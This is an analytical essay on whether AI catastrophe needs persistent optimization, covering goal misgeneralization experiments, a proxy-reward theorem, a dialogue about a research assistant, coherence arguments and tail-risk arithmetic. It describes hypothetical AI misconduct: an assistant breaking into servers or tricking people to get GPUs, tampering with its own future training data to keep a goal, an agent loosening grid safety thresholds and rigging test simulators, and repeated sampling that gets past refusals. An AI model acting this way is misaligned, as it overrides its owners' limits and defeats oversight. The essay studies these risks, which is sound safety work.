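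The objection also suggests that a group can make up for very inconsistent members. Suppose each member spends an hour a day on a shared project, as Bob does on his escape, at times independent of everyone else's. With fifty members, at least one person is working on it 88% of the time. With a hundred, the figure is nearly 99%, so the project goes on almost continuously even though nobody in the group is more persistent than Bob.

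Organizations can sustain a project in ways that a loose group of friends couldn't. They keep written records, so work can continue even when people forget things, and they replace members who leave. They also pay people to work toward goals that those people don't hold. Grace cites the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs and took about a hundred thousand people several years. Many of them didn't know what they were making. The project had a persistent aim, but most of the people who carried it out were never optimizing for it. She adds that even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the century, the project was not finished quickly.

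The 11 September attacks also depended on an organization. Nineteen men hijacked the aircraft, but others chose the plan, paid for it and recruited people to carry it out. If one attacker had lost interest for a month, that might not have stopped the attacks. Cole is the exception because he seems to have persisted on his own, but his problem was one that a single person could solve with pen and paper.

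Organizations don't necessarily optimize all the time either. Grace replaces "AI" with "corporation" in the usual argument for AI catastrophe. Corporations pursue goals, their goals differ from humanity's, and they can do things that no individual can. By the same reasoning, they should have taken control of the future, yet few people think they threaten human survival. She concludes that the argument must be incomplete.

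She lists some possible explanations. Corporations might not be coherent enough, which would suggest that consistency matters a good deal. They might not be clever enough, or the human beings in them might restrain them to some extent. The last explanation has some merit, because an organization that wants to do something terrible has to get its own members to do it. Some of them will refuse or warn others, and the more people a plan needs, the more likely it is to leak. If each of a hundred people independently had a 2% chance of giving a plan away, the plan would stay secret only about 13% of the time.

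A group of AI agents might lack this protection if they were all copies of one model, since copies with the same harmful goal would have no reason to report each other. But if the model had that goal only on some inputs, a copy whose input didn't trigger it might notice what the others were doing and report them.

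## A program that follows rules and never searches

Bob plans for an hour a day, and even people who live largely by habit plan some of the time. A program that never plans would instead follow a rule for each situation, without comparing alternatives. If such a program could cause a catastrophe, then causing one would not always require optimizing.

### Keys and chests

In 2019 Barnett proposed a game in which an observer can easily mistake a rule for a goal. An agent moves around a maze that contains keys and chests, and it picks up any key it walks onto. If it walks onto a chest while holding a key, the chest opens and the key disappears. The agent earns a reward for each chest it opens and nothing for keys.

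During training, chests outnumber keys. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), for example, uses mazes with three keys and ten chests. An agent that gathers keys does well there, because it keeps running into chests on the way and can soon open three, the most that three keys allow. After training, the experimenter swaps the numbers to ten keys and three chests. Seven of the keys are now useless, but an agent that has learned to gather keys will make long detours to collect them all. If time is short, it may never reach the chests.

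In *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, Barnett argued that this agent, which seems to want keys, may only be following a rule: move toward the nearest key in sight, or follow the wall if there is none. A feedforward network, which passes each input once through a fixed series of layers and keeps no memory, could apply this rule. Its only selection would be at the last layer, where it takes the action with the highest score.

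In his summary of the post, Rohin Shah called the rule equivalent to a key-maximizer, which is nearly right, but the rule can take a longer route. Suppose the agent is in a corridor with keys two and eight squares to its right and another three squares to its left. The rule sends it to the nearest key each time, so it goes right, then left, then right again, and walks 18 squares. A planner would go left first and collect all three keys in 14. Someone watching the agent in ordinary mazes might never notice the difference.

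Langosco, Koch and colleagues built the game for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) and trained feedforward networks to play it with twice as many chests as keys. When they reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. A rule of heading for anything that looks like a key would produce this mistake, but a player who wanted keys and understood the game wouldn't make it. Langosco and colleagues didn't check whether the network searched internally, and they say their work doesn't demonstrate mesa-optimization.

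Another of their experiments suggests that such an agent may have no single objective. In the game CoinRun, the researchers always put the coin against a wall at the right-hand end of the level during training. The agent had two parts, an actor that chose its moves and a critic that estimated how much reward lay ahead. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall. But when they let the agent pass through the wall, it kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. Someone who took the critic's estimates to be the agent's objective would have expected it to stop there.

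Collecting useless keys isn't malign generalization, because the agent does no worse than one that fails completely and opens no chests. Shah and colleagues describe a case that comes closer, in which an agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that one too. It steadily lost points, although it could see its losses and would have done better by standing still.

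### The red-seeking lunar lander

These are all games, and Hubinger and Wei Dai wanted a concrete failure to worry about in the 2019 discussion. Barnett, who had admitted his argument was incomplete, tried to supply one in January 2020 in *Malign generalization without internal search*.

The post describes a "switch-case agent", which repeatedly checks which of several listed situations it is in and carries out the actions listed for that situation. Barnett's example is a lunar lander. A landing pad is really a patch of ground between two flags, but every pad in training is also red, and the lander learns to use the colour:

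| Where the red ground is | Left thruster | Right thruster |
|---|---|---|
| To the left | 45% | 50% |
| To the right | 50% | 45% |
| Directly below | 35% | 35% |

If the pad is later blue and the crater red, the lander will steer competently into the crater. More knowledge wouldn't prevent this, because the lander already locates the red ground correctly. Barnett acknowledged that a safe landing in a crater is hardly a catastrophe, and suggested imagining a vehicle that veers off into the crater when it should have sat still and waited for instructions. That would be malign generalization, since doing nothing would have been better, but only one vehicle would be lost.

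Barnett expected readers to object that only a system that searches could be competent enough to do great damage. He replied that the agent's rules could call subroutines of any complexity, such as one that proves theorems or computes the fastest route to Paris. A commenter pointed out that finding the fastest route involves search. Barnett agreed, but said the outer rules, not the search, would cause the failure, because they would misclassify the situation and call the wrong subroutine.

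Hubinger thought such a program was still optimizing, with rules that switch its objective from case to case. He suspected that capabilities robust enough to pose a serious risk require optimization, though he was quite uncertain. Barnett found it unnatural to describe such an agent as maximizing anything. A person might be told to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. We could invent a function that the person maximizes, but we would learn no more from it than from the instruction.

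Barnett's reply shows that the misaligned part of a system doesn't have to be the part that searches. But an agent with search subroutines searches whenever its rules call one, which makes it a partial optimizer. The example therefore doesn't show that a program with no search at all could be highly competent. The post also doesn't describe a realistic large-scale harm.

### A theorem about competent agents

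*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies the opposite case, an agent that optimizes perfectly. The true reward *r* represents a designer's preferences by giving every possible outcome a score between −1 and 1. These preferences are too complicated to write down, so the agent gets a proxy reward *r̂*, which also scores outcomes, regardless of how the agent brings them about. The agent knows how likely each policy is to produce each outcome, and it carries out the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

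Two baselines define what counts as a catastrophe. *B* is the best expected true reward from a policy that contains no information about the environment or the designer's preferences. A typical example is a robot with an untrained, random network, which would probably just fall over. *U* is the best expected true reward from an agent that knows the environment but maximizes a reward function unrelated to those preferences. Marklund and colleagues expect *U* to be close to zero and much lower than *B*, because a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world into something unrecognizable. They call performance catastrophic if it is below a threshold *T*, which lies between *U* + *s*/2 and *B*. Here *s* is the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent maximizes the unrelated function. A catastrophe in this sense is a low expected score and doesn't have to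 involve irreversible harm to a society.

The main theorem makes two assumptions. The true rewards of different outcomes must be independent draws from one distribution, so that learning how good one outcome is tells the agent nothing about any other. The designer's preferences must also be independent of what the environment makes achievable. If the agent's expected true reward is nevertheless at least *T*, then

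I(*r*; *r̂*) ≥ (1/*a*) × D(*T* ‖ *U* + *s*/2).

The left side is the number of bits of information that the proxy contains about the true reward. On the right, *a* concerns how achievable outcomes are. For each outcome, we take the chance that a capable agent aiming for it would succeed, averaged over possible environments, and *a* is the highest of these chances. D measures how far apart two probabilities are:

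D(*p* ‖ *q*) = *p* log₂(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log₂((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

A very capable agent can safely maximize a proxy only if the proxy contains a minimum amount of information about what the designer wants. That amount grows as good outcomes become rarer and as any particular outcome becomes harder to guarantee. The agent needs a list of good outcomes long enough to include one it can achieve, which means roughly 1/*a* outcomes.

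If *T* is 0.5, *U* + *s*/2 is 0.001 and *a* is one in a billion, then *D* is about 4 bits and the proxy needs at least four billion bits, or half a gigabyte. A designer could supply that much. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be far larger, because specifying a single outcome might take terabytes and the list might need millions or billions of entries. The inequality is a theorem, but the claim that no designer could meet the requirement depends on these guesses about size.

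The independence assumption is also unrealistic, since people usually feel much the same about similar outcomes. A second theorem therefore assumes that outcomes fall into groups. Every outcome in a group has the same true reward, and the rewards of different groups are independent. The formula is the same, except that *a* now concerns the chance of reaching a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that *a* could remain tiny, but their argument assumes that the outcomes in a group are either all achievable or all unachievable. If a capable agent could reach some broad group of outcomes half the time, the requirement in the example would fall from four billion bits to eight bits.

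### Why random behaviour is safe in the model

Marklund and colleagues say that simple or random behaviour is safe under their conditions and that the danger comes from extraordinary competence. Their example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. If it acted at random, it would struggle even to get a change accepted. A superintelligent agent with a proxy that penalizes outages might loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that its code still passed the tests. These changes could cause a catastrophic blackout.

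However, random behaviour is safe mostly by definition. *T* can't be higher than *B*, so the best uninformed policy can never count as catastrophic. This is reasonable for a robot that just falls over, but less reasonable for a program that presses buttons at random in a missile silo.

The result also doesn't cover Barnett's lander, because training fitted its simple rules to the environment, so they aren't uninformed. Nor does the model require the agent to search while it acts. If someone copied the maximizing policy into an enormous table of rules, an agent following the table would produce the same outcomes without comparing anything. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that developers often train a system and then deploy it with its parameters frozen, so that it isn't explicitly optimizing in use. They leave for future work the question of when such systems are safe.

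A further theorem, called Goldilocks' Law, shows that weaker optimization can be useful. It adds a penalty that keeps the agent close to uninformed behaviour, which limits how hard the agent optimizes but not how often. However few bits the designer can supply, some proxy and some strength of penalty let the agent do better than *B*, provided that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in how well they really do.

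The paper doesn't treat an agent that pursues its objective only part of the time. A simple extension, which is not in the paper, is to suppose that the agent maximizes its proxy on a randomly chosen fraction *q* of separate occasions, with expected true reward *V*, and follows the best uninformed policy on the rest. Its average is *qV* + (1 − *q*)*B*, which falls below *T* only if

*q* > (*B* − *T*)/(*B* − *V*).

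If *B* is 0.5, *T* is 0.4 and *V* is 0, the agent can optimize on up to a fifth of occasions without its average becoming catastrophic. But an average is a poor guide if nobody can undo the harm from one occasion. An agent that optimizes on a tenth of occasions has an 88% chance of doing so at least once in twenty occasions.

### What rules can do without search

A program that only follows rules can do enormous harm if it is connected to something powerful. Suppose a government built a system that launched nuclear missiles whenever its sensors indicated an attack. One false reading could kill millions of people, even though the program had no goal and compared no plans. The people who built the missiles and connected them to the sensors would have done all the difficult work.

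The environment can also make a harm permanent. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to chop trees in a small world where trees grow back more slowly as fewer remain. As the agent got better at chopping, it cleared every tree in most copies of the world. It learned to leave some standing only after a long period of almost no reward. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent wiped out the trees permanently. A simple rule to chop the nearest tree would have been enough to do that.

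Rules help much less against obstacles that nobody foresaw. If someone repaints the crater grey, the lander won't look for another way in, whereas Bob would look for another way out if the guards repaired a broken camera. A program could have a separate rule for every situation, but thirty yes-or-no facts can combine in more than a billion ways, and something has to work out the right response to each. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* argues that an AI system capable of science on the scale of the Manhattan Project would have to overcome "many novel and diverse obstacles". Seizing power from people trying to prevent it would presumably involve such obstacles too.

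Rules can adapt if something outside the program keeps improving them. Bacteria don't plan, but they evolve resistance to new antibiotics because the variants that survive the drugs reproduce. If a developer regularly retrained a rule-following system, the search done in training could likewise find ways past new obstacles. If nothing updates the rules, people can stop the program by changing whatever its rules respond to, provided they notice the problem before the damage is permanent.

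## A research assistant that plans only within its task

New obstacles keep turning up in research, so a program that only follows rules would be of little use, and a system that could carry out a research project would have to plan. But it might plan only about the project, which would make it a partial optimizer that was very capable and perhaps safe. *Context-dependent consequentialism*, an unfinished dialogue between the AI safety researchers Jeremy Gillen and Matt MacDermott, is about how likely such a system is.

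MacDermott and Gillen imagine an AI that can complete a six-month machine learning project by the methods a person would use. It sets an objective, breaks it into smaller ones, tests ideas and revises its plans. They agree that this takes some goal-directedness, but disagree about what the system would do if it needed more GPUs (the chips that most AI research runs on) than its owners had given it, and could break into a server that has some. MacDermott thinks it might know how to do this and never see a reason to, while Gillen expects it to try.

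MacDermott distinguishes a system that works toward one fixed goal in every context from one that can work toward goals, but whose goals depend on the context. He thinks high capability implies only the second, and that the first is much more obviously dangerous. Gillen claims that high capability brings long-term goals that stay the same across contexts, and that context-dependent goals are unstable once a system reflects on them.

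The research assistant always pursues its goal but considers only some ways of achieving it, like the chess program that never considers bribing its opponent. The goal explains why the assistant ran one experiment before another, but not why it left the server alone. MacDermott calls such a goal "context-dependent", a term he also uses for goals that are active only in some situations.

### From memorized plans to plans made on the spot

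Gillen describes a spectrum of programs. At one end, a program repeats a memorized sequence of actions. At the other, a program chooses every action as it goes, by reasoning backward from a target outcome to the action most likely to produce it. Programs in between have memorized patterns instead of exact actions. The more abstract the patterns are, the more a situation can differ from the program's training and still be one it can handle.

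A laboratory rat in *Two Tales of AI Takeover* can illustrate the spectrum from memorized movements to planning. The rat has learned to take three steps and press a lever when a note sounds. If the experimenter then puts it six steps away, a rat that had memorized its movements would still take three steps and stop short of the lever, while one that had learned to go to the lever would take six. If a wall also blocked the way, the rat would need to find a new route, which is closer to planning.

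In a published conversation, Scott Alexander and Eliezer Yudkowsky discuss what a system at the planning end would look like from outside. Yudkowsky says he would start to suspect that a blender had the goal of blending apples, and wasn't just good at it, if it spat out oranges, pushed itself off the counter, broke into the place where the apples were kept and blended those, and managed this in several different houses. People in this debate call such a system a consequentialist, because it picks its actions for their consequences.

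MacDermott accepted the spectrum and put his research assistant a little toward the memorizing end. He added that one system can be at different points for different tasks. It might plan many moves ahead in chess but tell jokes by repeating ones it has heard, without considering their effect.

### How habits could add up to a researcher

MacDermott distinguishes how much a system knows from how much it plans about. He imagines developers taking a model that knows a great deal but can't manage a long project, and training it on machine-learning research until it can. Along the way it discovers some strategies that the developers dislike, such as breaking into servers, and they penalize the ones they notice. The finished model knows many strategies and can invent a few, but it never starts searching everything it knows for ways to reach its goal. MacDermott calls it "superhumanly useful without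 being extremely dangerous", but he acknowledges that some of the bad strategies get past the developers, so it isn't harmless.

Gillen first took MacDermott to mean a consequentialist with a list of forbidden strategies. Gillen thought such a system could exist and remain stable, but that getting the prohibitions into an AI would be about as hard as getting the right goal into it. MacDermott meant something looser, a system that learns from records of human work and might learn to combine human tactics in new ways. If seizing GPUs isn't among those tactics, the idea doesn't come up, so the system doesn't need a rule against it.

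Gillen and MacDermott also disagree about what makes a system more capable. Gillen thinks a more capable system relies more on search and less on memory. MacDermott thinks learning systems improve mainly by storing more of the results of useful computation. He compares two chess programs that search in the same way, but one judges positions by a few hand-written rules and the other by estimates it has learned. The second plays much better without doing any more planning. Similarly, a research assistant might improve because its habits get better and fit together better.

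AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, shows that a strong planner can be confined to its task. Yudkowsky calls it "relatively narrowly consequentialist". He would consider it broader, and frightening, if it played badly on purpose to tempt people into more games, or copied itself onto poorly defended servers to win more often, without being trained to do so. But AlphaGo can only make Go moves, and these can't give it access to a server. A research assistant has to write and run code, look things up and ask people for help, and taking over someone else's computers would require the same actions.

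### Why research might not stay within bounds

Gillen notes that when researchers are stuck, they notice what knowledge they lack, work out how to get it, and use it to plan further. An AI capable of research must have practised this in thousands of settings. He argues that it would be odd if the AI could draw on libraries and experiments when planning, but not on what it already knew about servers.

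He grants that a program with such a blind spot is logically possible, since its habit of fetching knowledge might not have generalized to every topic. But if the habit had generalized that badly, the system would also fail on new research problems, which both of them have assumed it can solve.

Gillen then describes how the system would get the GPUs. It needs more computing power, so it looks for sources and finds a server. It tries searching for login details, asking people for access, tricking them into granting it, and using a program it is allowed to run to gain wider permissions. If all of these fail, it looks for another source or a way to manage without one. Gillen claims that any truly new six-month project has more than ten parts that differ more from the training data than getting the GPUs does.

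He called that comparison his crux and admitted that "different" had no exact meaning. The comparison depends on how readily the training algorithm carries a skill from one task to another, and neither of them had a way to measure that. MacDermott had no refutation at first. Gillen later argued that the details of the algorithm hardly matter when a system has learned from millions of varied problems. MacDermott disagreed because he thought a great deal depends on how the learner stores what it knows.

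MacDermott's example was the reversal curse, a weakness of some language models. Such a model can name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but can't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. It would find it easier to plan how to convince Cruise that you know his mother than how to convince his mother that you know him. Gillen replied that such gaps affect particular facts, not the habit of looking for facts. A planner that can't recall something can still list related things until it remembers, or think of places to look it up. This answers the example well, since a system with six months to spare can usually recover a missing fact, but it is a weaker answer to MacDermott's main point that the system may never start looking.

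The comparison with new research is also better evidence of what the system could do than of what it would do, which Gillen and MacDermott agreed was the real question. A chemist who solves new problems every week could easily steal a rival's notebook. Most don't, although theft is much closer to everyday experience than their research is. Those who think of it and refuse are obeying the kind of prohibition that Gillen considers stable but hard to train, while those who never think of it are like MacDermott's assistant.

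### A forbidden letter and a research style

In the second half of the dialogue, MacDermott offers three thought experiments to show that training can shape a planner's behaviour without changing its goal. In the first, developers train a model to answer "blah" whenever the prompt contains "blah", and to plan as usual otherwise. He was more than 80% confident that the model would normally learn a simple if-then rule for those prompts rather than search for ways to say "blah".

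Gillen was less sure, because from the outside a model with the rule would look the same as a model with a compulsion, or one that found "blah" beautiful. The same weights produce every word, which might favour running the same planning process for all of them. A model might also use the easy words as time to plan ahead. He eventually conceded the point for a single word, but not for longer behaviour. MacDermott suggested testing this by training a network to carry out some complicated procedure, adding the "blah" task, and looking inside to see whether the network had modified the procedure or bypassed it.

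In the second experiment, the model can't use the letter "g" in its written reasoning while it learns to solve hard problems. MacDermott expected the model to find some ways around the ban, such as synonyms, but also to use fewer techniques with names like "graph aggregation". He thought the ban would change which strategies the model considered without changing how it judged them. Gillen agreed for problems with many solutions. If a problem had only one solution, he expected the model to find it however many g's it contained, because training would have penalized every failure.

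In the third case, another AI model scores the assistant's ideas by how closely they resemble the style of Jürgen Schmidhuber, a well-known AI researcher, and the developers train the assistant to score highly. MacDermott thought the assistant would then overlook some good strategies that other models would pursue. Gillen replied that training could produce the style in many ways, such as through a changed preference, a habit or a bias in memory, and that these would lead to different behaviour in new situations. After six months, an assistant with only a habit might notice that it rarely had certain kinds of ideas and practise having them. If the style were part of its goal, it would probably keep the style even after discovering that it hindered the research.

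By the end, Gillen accepted that things other than goals affect what a capable planner does. He and MacDermott still disagreed about how long such influences last when they get in the way. MacDermott expects them to carry over reliably to new situations, while Gillen expects the general habit of solving problems to often override them.

### What contradictory preferences cost

If training did produce an assistant that planned only within its task, it might not stay that way. Grace (2021) argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that contradictory preferences create a pressure toward consistency. Her example is a program that deals with a gym for its owner. It agrees to a membership at $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. Its owner now pays $6 a week for less than the original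 $5 membership offered.

The program acts as if mornings were worth at least $2 when the gym offers them and at most $1 when the gym wants them back. If the program never learned, the gym could repeat the two offers, adding a dollar to the weekly fee each round. After ten rounds, the owner would be paying $15 a week to use the gym in the evenings. This is called a money pump, and it stops as soon as the program settles on one value for the mornings. At $3 it would buy and keep them, and at 50 cents it would never buy them.

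Grace was answering Rohin Shah, who had pointed out that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. The program might enjoy accepting offers, for example, and so have lost nothing it cared about. Grace replied that what happens inside a system matters too. Two couples might be sitting in parked cars, one happy to be there and the other unable to agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The cars look the same, but the second will probably drive off once the couple agrees. Similarly, a program that really cares about money has a reason to change, even if an observer could invent a utility function that its current behaviour maximizes.

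The pressure could work in three ways. A system might revise its own preferences, its makers or its training might select for consistent versions, or consistent systems might outcompete inconsistent ones. Grace expects the resulting system to have much the same goals as before, but to waste less effort and so pursue them more forcefully. She doesn't know how strong the pressure is. It has not made humans consistent in hundreds of thousands of years, though developers can change an AI system much faster than evolution changes people.

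But a preference that varies with the situation doesn't have to be contradictory. Grace mentions a creature that values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and at ten on other days, and she agrees that it faces no obvious internal pressure to change. A trader could sell it a red ball for fourteen blue ones every Tuesday, buy it back for eleven every Wednesday and make three blue balls a week. But the creature may be getting what it wants, like someone who rents a suit for a day. It has a reason to change only if it also cares, on both days, about how many blue balls it ends up with. Its owner may have a reason to change it anyway, if the owner would never trade fifteen blue balls for a red one.

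The research assistant is more like this creature than like the gym program. When it ignores other people's servers, it only misses chances to finish its project sooner. That doesn't let anyone pump money out of it, so the pressure on it would come mainly from developers who reward finished projects.

### Values that depend on the situation

*Contra "Strong Coherence"*, a 2023 post by DragonGod, argues that a fixed goal is the wrong model for intelligent systems in general. A strongly coherent system would choose every action to maximize one unchanging utility function. DragonGod prefers shard theory, an account by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner in which values are "contextual influences on decision making" that reinforcement strengthens or weakens.

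The main evidence comes from animals. Fear, play, friendship and love presumably evolved because they helped mammals survive and breed, yet mammals seem to value them for their own sake rather than as means to one final goal. DragonGod describes the post as low-confidence speculation and asks for experiments on whether AI systems become more coherent as developers scale them up. One commenter expected reinforcement learning to make models more coherent, because it rewards a much narrower range of outcomes than training on text does.

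Another argument for contextual values relies on counting. If a system could have any of three goals in each of twenty kinds of situation, there would be 3²⁰ possible combinations, or about 3.5 billion. Only three have the same goal in every situation. This count may be informative about an untrained network, but training doesn't pick combinations at random. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* makes a similar criticism of a different counting argument, which concludes that models will probably deceive their trainers. It cites a parody by Pope, which argues that image generators secretly draw llamas and then erase them, because there are so many ways to do so.

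A stronger argument in *Two Tales of AI Takeover* is that a model needs a goal to get past obstacles in a task, but doesn't need the same goal in every task. A model might work to get someone to a meeting next Thursday, and on another occasion investigate a scientific question. It could do both capably because the goal comes from the prompt. Only a general standard, such as helpfully and honestly doing what the user asked, would stay the same.

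This supports MacDermott's view that capability doesn't require one fixed goal, but it doesn't show that the assistant will leave the server alone. A thousand assistants might have unrelated goals that each last for one project, and extra GPUs would help with almost all of them. The limit on which strategies the assistant considers would protect the server, but a system can lose that limit without ever acquiring a permanent goal.

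### What the assistant might do if it reflects

Gillen and MacDermott ran out of time before they reached Gillen's other claim, that context-dependent goals don't survive reflection. Suppose the assistant realizes halfway through its project that its developer will soon switch it to answering customers' emails, and that it will then care nothing about the project. That would be a loss by the standards of its present goal, so it might leave instructions for its later self or tamper with the data for its next round of training, which would spread that goal to other contexts.

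*Two Tales* replies that this gives a system only some reason to preserve its goal. A person who wants money has some reason to rob a badly guarded bank, but won't rob it unless that seems best all things considered. The email-answering goal would also give the system a reason to undo whatever it had arranged for the research goal. But the system would have far more time to make such arrangements during a six-month project than in the ten minutes it takes to answer an email, so the goal of the longest task is the most likely to spread.

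A commenter under DragonGod's post thought that agents would remove contradictions among the things they care about most without becoming maximizers of a single function, since that change would conflict with their existing values. DragonGod asked another commenter whether they would take a pill that turned them into such a maximizer. One commenter replied that agents who refused the pill could still build a maximizer. DragonGod answered that nobody knows how to design a capable one, because developers can only find capable systems through training. The commenter thought this might change within a few years. An assistant that does machine-learning research might be among the first to design one.

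Developers could try to prevent reflection. A commenter under *Context-dependent consequentialism* hoped for a system that plans well enough to be useful but never notices conflicts among its instructions. The commenter compared it to a man who keeps accounts for the Nazis for forty years and thinks only about accounting. Another participant was unconvinced, because solving hard problems involves failing and rethinking one's strategy. The commenter then suggested letting the system rethink its methods but not anything at a higher level. The participant agreed that this was possible but doubted that ordinary training could do it reliably, because the block would have to hold through six months of work on a nearly impossible problem, even while it got in the way of the solution.

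### When the permitted methods run out

On an easy project, MacDermott's assistant and Gillen's would behave the same way. Both would run useful experiments on the GPUs they had. They would behave differently only when every permitted method had failed. Good behaviour on routine work is therefore weak evidence that the assistant will stay within its task on difficult work, which is where its owners would most want to use it.

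Even a fairly reliable limit might not last a whole project. If the assistant has a 2% chance of looking beyond its permitted methods at each serious obstacle, it has about a 55% chance of doing so at least once in a project with forty such obstacles. If the limit works as MacDermott describes, because the assistant doesn't think of outside strategies, the chance at each obstacle could be much lower. If Gillen is right, the chance would rise as the permitted options ran out.

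Some AI agents went beyond their assigned scope in 2026, which counts against assuming that such limits hold by default. But this doesn't show that a goal persisted from one context to another, since a goal that came from the prompt and ended with it could have the same effect. To test for persistence, researchers would have to remove the original instructions and any notes the model had left, then see whether the model still worked toward the goal.

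Owners can also make the obstacle less dangerous by giving the assistant an easy way to ask for more computing power. It would then run out of permitted methods less often. Asking people for access is one of the steps on Gillen's route to the GPUs, and it is harmless if they are free to refuse. The assistant would still need to accept a refusal, and owners would still need to secure the server well.

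## A model that gives a dangerous answer once in a million times

If the research assistant tried to break into a server on only one project in a thousand, most of its owners would never see it happen. But a developer who sold the assistant to a million owners should expect about a thousand attempts.

### The inputs a system will meet

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) sets out a six-premise argument for AI catastrophe, none of which requires a system to seek power all the time. The first premise is that people will be able to build AI systems that plan, understand what power would do for them and outperform the best humans at important tasks. The second is that people will have strong incentives to build them. The third is that systems that don't seek power in unintended ways on any input they would meet in use will be much harder to build than systems that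 do so on some inputs but still look attractive to deploy.

The fourth premise is that some deployed systems will receive inputs that lead them to seek power and together do great damage, say more than a trillion dollars' worth. The fifth is that this power-seeking will grow, in aggregate, until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity, and the sixth is that this would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith put the chance of all this happening by 2070 at about 5%, and in 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

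He calls a system "fully aligned" if problems with its objectives never lead it to misbehave on any input the laws of physics allow. Those inputs include reports that an asteroid, a nuclear bomb and a bolt of lightning have all hit the same bridge in Indiana in the same millisecond. A "practically aligned" system only has to behave well on the inputs it will actually receive, so there may be many others on which it would plan toward a harmful goal.

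Carlsmith thinks we ultimately care about practical alignment. Developers can achieve it by making the system's objectives safe on some set of inputs and then keeping all other inputs away from the system. The larger the safe set, the less they have to control the inputs. A company can probably predict most of the inputs to an AI that only sorts parcels, but it can't do that for a chatbot that lets millions of strangers type whatever they like.

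Human ambition also depends on the opportunities people get. Carlsmith points out that it makes little sense for most people to devote themselves to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. Someone who watched them for years without offering them such a cheque might conclude that they didn't care about money.

### A million chances

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer with probability *p* on each input, independently of the others. The chance that it gets through *N* inputs without giving one is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance of at least one dangerous answer is

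1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If *p* is one in a million and *N* is a million, the chance of at least one dangerous answer is about 63%. A batch of a million inputs would produce one dangerous answer on average, but some batches would produce two or three and about 37% would produce none. With three million inputs, the chance of at least one rises to 95%.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model that produces a harmful output once in a million queries would do so daily, on average, if it received a million queries a day. People now send language models billions of queries a day. At two billion, the same rate would produce two thousand dangerous answers a day.

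Ordinary testing would almost certainly miss failures this rare. A tester who tried a thousand inputs would have a 99.9% chance of seeing no dangerous answers. To be 95% confident that the rate was below one in a million, she would need about three million tests without a failure.

The rate *p* is also an average, and different models can share it. One model might fail every time on one prompt in a million, while another might fail on any prompt once in a million attempts. Both are equally likely to fail at least once in a million new prompts. But repeating a single prompt a million times would probably produce a failure in the second model and almost certainly wouldn't in the first.

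Angell and colleagues tested the effect of repetition by giving 313 harmful requests to five small models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When the researchers randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 18%.

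An automated judge decided which answers were harmful, and its mistakes matter more as the number of answers grows. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of the requests would seem to have produced a harmful answer even if none had. The requests were for things like a deceptive email to get someone's bank details, which are harmful but far from catastrophic.

### Ten steps in a row

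The same kind of arithmetic can be reassuring when a harmful plan has many steps. Suppose a plan needs ten steps, and a model takes each one 4% of the time, independently of the rest. The chance that it takes all ten in one attempt is 0.04¹⁰, or about one in 100 trillion. In a million attempts, the chance of at least one success would be about one in a hundred million. A model that made two billion attempts a day would take about 130 years on average to succeed once.

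This calculation depends almost entirely on the assumption that the steps are independent. In each row of the table, the model has a 4% chance of taking the first step:

| How the steps are connected | Average number of attempts needed |
|---|---|
| All ten steps must happen in one attempt, independently | about 100 trillion |
| Finished steps stay finished, and each attempt gives a 4% chance of adding the next | 250 |
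| After the first step, each later step in the same attempt has a 90% chance | about 65 |
| Something in the input sets off either all ten steps or none | 25 |

A file, a stolen password or a running program can preserve progress from one step to the next, much as Bob's memory preserved his planning from one day to the next. If the first step starts a program that can do the other nine by itself, the model doesn't need to give another dangerous answer.

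Measuring how often a model takes each step wouldn't distinguish the first row from the last, because the rate is 4% in both. A tester would have to check whether the same attempts contain several of the steps. If 4% of attempts contain the first step and nearly all of those also contain the second, multiplying the rates would underestimate how often the two steps occur together.

### One act or many

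A single dangerous answer matters most when it can cause the harm by itself. For example, one command from a system that controls a dam could flood a town. Other harms take many acts. A system that diverts a few dollars from a payment would have to do it many times to ruin a bank.

Suppose a harm needs ten acts and each input has a one-in-a-million chance of producing one. The chance of ten or more acts is about one in nine million after a million inputs, 54% after ten million, and 99.5% after twenty million. Needing more acts therefore gives good protection until the expected number of acts gets close to the number needed, and very little after that.

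Carlsmith's trillion dollars of damage could come from a million small acts that each did a million dollars' worth. At two billion inputs a day and a rate of one in a million, a model would reach that total in 500 days. But a trillion dollars is only about 1% of what the world produces in a year, and people could repair much of the damage as it happened. To disempower humanity, the acts would have to build on each other, for example by each leaving the system with more money or access than it had before.

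Harms that accumulate also give people time to respond. If a developer notices the problem after three incidents and fixes it, a harm that takes a thousand incidents won't happen. The developer may be slow to notice if the incidents are small and each affects a different customer, since no customer would see the pattern. If a harm takes only one act, the developer may have no earlier incident to learn from.

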